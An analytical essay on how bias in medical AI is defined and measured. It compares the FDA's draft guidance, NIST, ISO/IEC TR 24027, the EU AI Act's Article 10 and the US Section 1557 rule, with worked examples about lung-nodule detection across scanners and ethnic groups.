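In *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Fletcher and colleagues measure bias first and then choose a standard of fairness, which suggests a compromise between the technical and moral views. Someone who prefers to define bias as error can likewise measure the error first and then ask whether it wrongs anyone.

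This works well for pulse oximeters. Engineers can measure the error without settling who deserves what, and hospitals can then decide how much error to tolerate and what to do about it. The kidney equations also changed this way in the United States, where researchers reported each equation's errors and a task force weighed them against other considerations. Keeping the steps separate made clear what patients would gain and lose.

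Critics can reply that the first step isn't free of values, because somebody has already chosen what the system should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss this as "problem formulation", the task of turning a vague aim such as health into a variable that a dataset contains. They suggest that the choice of label may be the most important decision in building a predictive algorithm. If the developers of the care-management algorithm had tested it only against cost, they would have found almost no error, and so no bias to judge in the second step.

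Fletcher and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. Their third criterion, alongside bias and fairness, is appropriateness, or whether an algorithm suits its purpose. Their example is a model from the 1990s that predicted whether pneumonia patients would die within 30 days, so that a hospital could send low-risk patients home. It rated patients with asthma and other lung problems as low-risk. According to the paper, the historical data did show fewer deaths among these patients, because people used to breathing problems sought help sooner. But they were also more vulnerable to complications, so sending them home would have been dangerous. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the model predicted the wrong outcome and that predicting the severity of the infection might have been better.

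The example partly supports the reply, because checking for errors against the recorded deaths wouldn't have exposed the problem. However, it doesn't show that choosing a target always involves a disputed value. Everyone involved presumably wanted to keep patients alive, and the developers chose a poor way to do it. A lung specialist could have corrected them without changing anyone's moral views. Choosing between avoidable cost and illness is different, because a specialist in care management could explain the consequences of each, but the hospital would still have to decide what the programme is for.

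Defenders of the compromise can also accept that values determine the target without conceding that they determine the measurement. The manufacturer had chosen cost as the target, but when it repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis, it confirmed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The manufacturer and the researchers would have found it harder to agree if they had first asked whether the algorithm was unjust.

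The compromise therefore needs an earlier step, in which developers state and defend the target. For a language model, they would also have to say which details about the patient they varied, since a test that changes only race can't detect a difference by income. Measuring the error and judging whether it is unfair can then follow as Fletcher and colleagues propose. A hospital that skips the earlier step could correctly report that its algorithm has almost no error, but its sickest patients might still miss out on help.

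## The definitions used by regulators and standards bodies

A researcher can choose a definition of bias to suit a study, but a company that sells a diagnostic model has to work with the definitions that regulators and standards bodies have adopted. These affect which patients, hospitals and machines the company tests the model on. The table compares five official texts:

- draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
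- Special Publication 1270 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from two international standards bodies
- Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act
- a US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare

| Text | Source | Manifestation | Affected entities | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
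| FDA draft | Limited training data or mistaken assumptions in machine learning | Systematically incorrect results | All or some of the device's intended patients | The correct result |
| NIST | Institutions, data and computation, human thinking | Anything from inaccurate outputs to disadvantage for a group | Individuals, organisations and society | Varies with the category |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | None | Different treatment | Objects, people or groups | How the system treats others |
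| AI Act, Article 10 | Mainly data | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, or illegal discrimination | People | Safety and EU law |
| Section 1557 rule | Use of a decision support tool | Discrimination | Patients, by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability | US civil rights law |

Only the last two are law, and Article 10 will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

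### The FDA's error definition

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes bias as a possible tendency to give wrong results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", as quoted in Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes the rest of the definition, which attributes the tendency to limited training data or erroneous assumptions in machine learning. The FDA thus defines bias as a kind of error and, unlike most definitions in research papers, specifies its source.

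A manufacturer therefore has to compare the device's results with correct diagnoses separately for different kinds of patients and equipment. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is concerned that a model may learn to recognise features of images from a particular scanner or clinic, and that it may perform differently if some demographic groups are underrepresented in its data. As a starting point, the FDA recommends validation data that sufficiently represent the patients the device is for.

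Representative data may still contain too few people from a small group to measure the error rate for that group reliably. Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on 1,000 patients, of whom 10% are ill and 5% belong to one ethnic group. The test will include about five ill patients from that group, so a single missed case changes the group's measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points. The manufacturer therefore needs more patients from that group than a representative sample would contain.

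A manufacturer could also meet the definition without asking whether the model's target is fair, because the FDA's concern here is whether a device is safe and effective. Better testing can't fix an unfair target, such as that of the algorithm that predicted cost in place of need.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The wording could change before it is finalised. Even final FDA guidance generally makes recommendations, and manufacturers may take other approaches. The pulse oximeter guidance is on the agency's second-tier list.

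### Voluntary standards from NIST and ISO

NIST's publication has a much wider scope. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, divide bias into three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice.
- Statistical and computational bias comes from errors such as training a model on an unrepresentative sample.
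- Human bias comes from systematic errors in people's thinking, including how they interpret a system's output.

They write that bias is "not always a negative phenomenon", and that some biases in AI are purposeful and beneficial, as when a shopping site learns a customer's tastes. They also consider it impossible to eliminate the risk of bias. A developer who follows them can't promise an unbiased model, and has to explain which biases would be harmful and how to control them.

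That work extends beyond the model. For example, a developer could check for human bias by showing radiologists some deliberately wrong outputs and counting how often they accept them. Schwartz and colleagues argue that organisations rely too heavily on technical fixes and overlook institutional causes. But their chart of about 50 kinds of bias lists only three as systemic, so it gives developers looking for those causes little help in finding them.

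They also summarise how US law treats bias, and find no uniform way of measuring it. Under a well-known test from employment guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This test would work badly for diagnosis. A model that flags 24% of one group and 17% of another would fail, because the ratio is 71%, even if the disease is half as common in the second group and the model detects it equally well in both.

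Under disability law, an employer's test can illegally "screen out" a disabled applicant who could do the job, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing average results between groups may not detect this. Two people with different disabilities may need different adjustments, so the test may still screen out one of them even if disabled applicants as a group do as well on average as other applicants.

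ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, defines bias as treating some objects, people or groups systematically differently from others. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) quotes this definition from ISO. Under it, a difference in treatment doesn't have to be unfair or harmful to count as bias. Developers have to make comparisons to apply the definition, but it doesn't specify which groups to compare or which fairness metric to use.

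Schwartz and colleagues quote another ISO definition, in which bias is the degree to which a reference value "deviates from the truth". A model that makes the same error on everyone's scans could be biased under this definition but not under the first. A hospital contract that requires a model to be free of bias "as defined by ISO" would be ambiguous unless it named the standard.

Neither text is binding. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and an ISO technical report provides information without setting requirements.

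### The AI Act regulates bias without defining it

Article 3 of the AI Act defines about 70 terms, including "risk", "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not "bias". The amended Article 3 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't define it either. Article 14 explains "automation bias", but that is people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

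Developers have to infer the meaning of bias from the European Commission's *Article 10*, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. It requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Any one of these effects is enough, so a bias that endangers every patient equally would count. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The article therefore combines concerns from definitions of bias as error and as unfairness.

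Article 10 also requires developers to consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is one of its most useful requirements for medicine. The developers of the care-management algorithm would have had to examine whether spending was an equally good measure of need for everyone.

The focus on data has limits, because models trained on balanced data can still perform unequally. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that bias can arise from real-world use as well as from historical data. Other articles address some of these limits. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become future inputs, and Article 13 requires instructions for use to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness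 and non-discrimination regulations* (2025), which is mainly about how these duties fit discrimination law, similarly finds that the Act regulates both the data going into high-risk systems and the monitoring of their outputs.

The EU AI Act's timetable changed in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk products such as medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028, while those for systems the Act lists separately as high-risk begin on 2 December 2027. According to Gleiss Lutz, medical devices remain fully covered despite a proposal to exempt them from much of the Act. This may change, because the Commission can limit duties that overlap with equally protective product laws, and Taylor Wessing notes that a pending revision of medical device law could make that law the main framework.

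### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Article 10 allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI.

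The organisation may use these data only if it cannot do the work effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect patients' privacy but could make bias harder to monitor. A hospital that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a model may have to collect them again a year later to check whether the correction still works. The ban on access by other parties could also complicate an independent audit. Most importantly, the extended permission in Article 4a creates no new duty to look for bias.

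### The US rule on decision support tools

The Section 1557 rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, concerns how hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding use tools to support decisions about care. It covers formulas and flowcharts as well as AI, so it would include the old kidney equation with its race multiplier.

Under the rule, these organisations must not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duties apply to the organisation that uses the tool, but customers are likely to ask the developer for the tool's inputs and its results by group.

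The duty to identify tools is narrower than the ban on discrimination. A chest X-ray model may have no input for race, even though researchers can often identify a patient's race from its internal representation of the image. A hospital that searched only for tools that take race as an input would overlook that model, but the ban would still apply.

In US federal purchasing policy, bias means a political slant. An executive order of July 2025 requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape their answers. A model could meet this requirement and still give worse medical advice to women. A developer who adjusts a model to counter stereotypes might reduce bias as another official standard defines it, but be accused of adding bias under this order.

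### Worse results on one scanner, or for one ethnic group

Suppose a model looks for lung nodules on CT scans. It detects 90% of nodules on images from Brand A scanners but 70% on images from Brand B, because nearly all its training images came from Brand A. Now suppose every hospital has the same scanner, but the model detects 90% of nodules in one ethnic group and 70% in another, which was underrepresented in its training data.

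| Text | Worse on Brand B | Worse for one ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Biased | Biased |
| NIST | Statistical bias | Statistical bias, possibly with a systemic cause |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Biased, because images are objects | Biased |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Covered as a risk to health | Covered as a risk to health and possibly as discrimination |
| Section 1557 rule | Not covered unless a protected group is worse off | Covered if the gap amounts to discrimination |

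Under the FDA's definition, whether the gap counts as AI bias depends on its cause. If Brand B's images were too blurred to show small nodules, more training data wouldn't help, and the model might have made no mistaken assumption. Strictly speaking, the missed nodules would then not be AI bias. The manufacturer would still need to warn hospitals about them, because the risk to patients scanned on Brand B would be the same.

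The scanner problem can also turn into an ethnic one. Suppose 80% of patients in Group 1 have Brand A scans and 20% have Brand B scans, while in Group 2 the proportions are reversed. The model performs equally well for both groups on any given scanner, but its overall detection rates differ:

Group 1: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

Group 2: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

The Section 1557 rule could now apply to the gap of 12 percentage points, although whether the gap is unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question. A developer who compared only ethnic groups would find the gap but might wrongly conclude that the model needed more images from Group 2. Adding those images would help little if they also came mostly from Brand A scanners. A developer who compared only scanners would find the cause but not which group bore most of the harm. The developer needs both comparisons, and the FDA's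 approach is the most likely of the five to prompt them because it explicitly covers equipment as well as patients.

### Whether broad definitions help

Broad definitions protect patients whom a list of protected attributes would miss. The make of scanner used on a patient is not a protected attribute, but a missed nodule is just as dangerous whatever caused it. A broad definition can also cover unforeseen problems, which is useful when the technology changes faster than the law.

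None of the five texts sets a maximum gap between groups or a single way to measure it. If the lung model detected 90% of nodules in men and 84% in women, one manufacturer could call the gap acceptable and another could call it bias, both citing the same text. A manufacturer could also choose its measure after seeing the results. Research on health equity has a similar weakness. Efird, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* that only 22 of 166 articles on AI and health equity defined health equity, and they warn that vague definitions risk directing resources to the most advantaged group.

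A narrower definition wouldn't necessarily solve this. Emory and Grossman describe two identical dice, both weighted to land on six. A gambler uses one to cheat, while a class uses the other openly in a challenge where the teacher rewards sixes and allows any method. The dice have the same measurable tendency, but the purpose and openness of their use differ. A regulator who set one permitted gap for all medical AI would face the same problem, because a gap that is harmless in a tool that schedules appointments could be deadly in one that detects sepsis.

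The care-management algorithm predicted spending accurately but still gave sicker Black patients less help. Emory and Grossman therefore go too far when they claim that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias, meaning a mismatch between a system and real-world data. A regulator who accepted their claim might stop checking for discrimination once a model's predictions matched the records.

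Broad definitions therefore seem better for deciding what to examine, as long as developers must commit to a standard for each device. Before testing the lung model, its manufacturer could state which groups and scanners it will compare, the lowest acceptable detection rate for each, and why that rate is safe. Regulators and hospitals could then dispute these choices before anyone saw the results. PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging studies of prediction models, could help them check whether the tests were sound. The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 of the AI Act are a bigger obstacle to this approach than the Act's lack of a definition of bias, because they let a manufacturer argue that it need not publish results by group.
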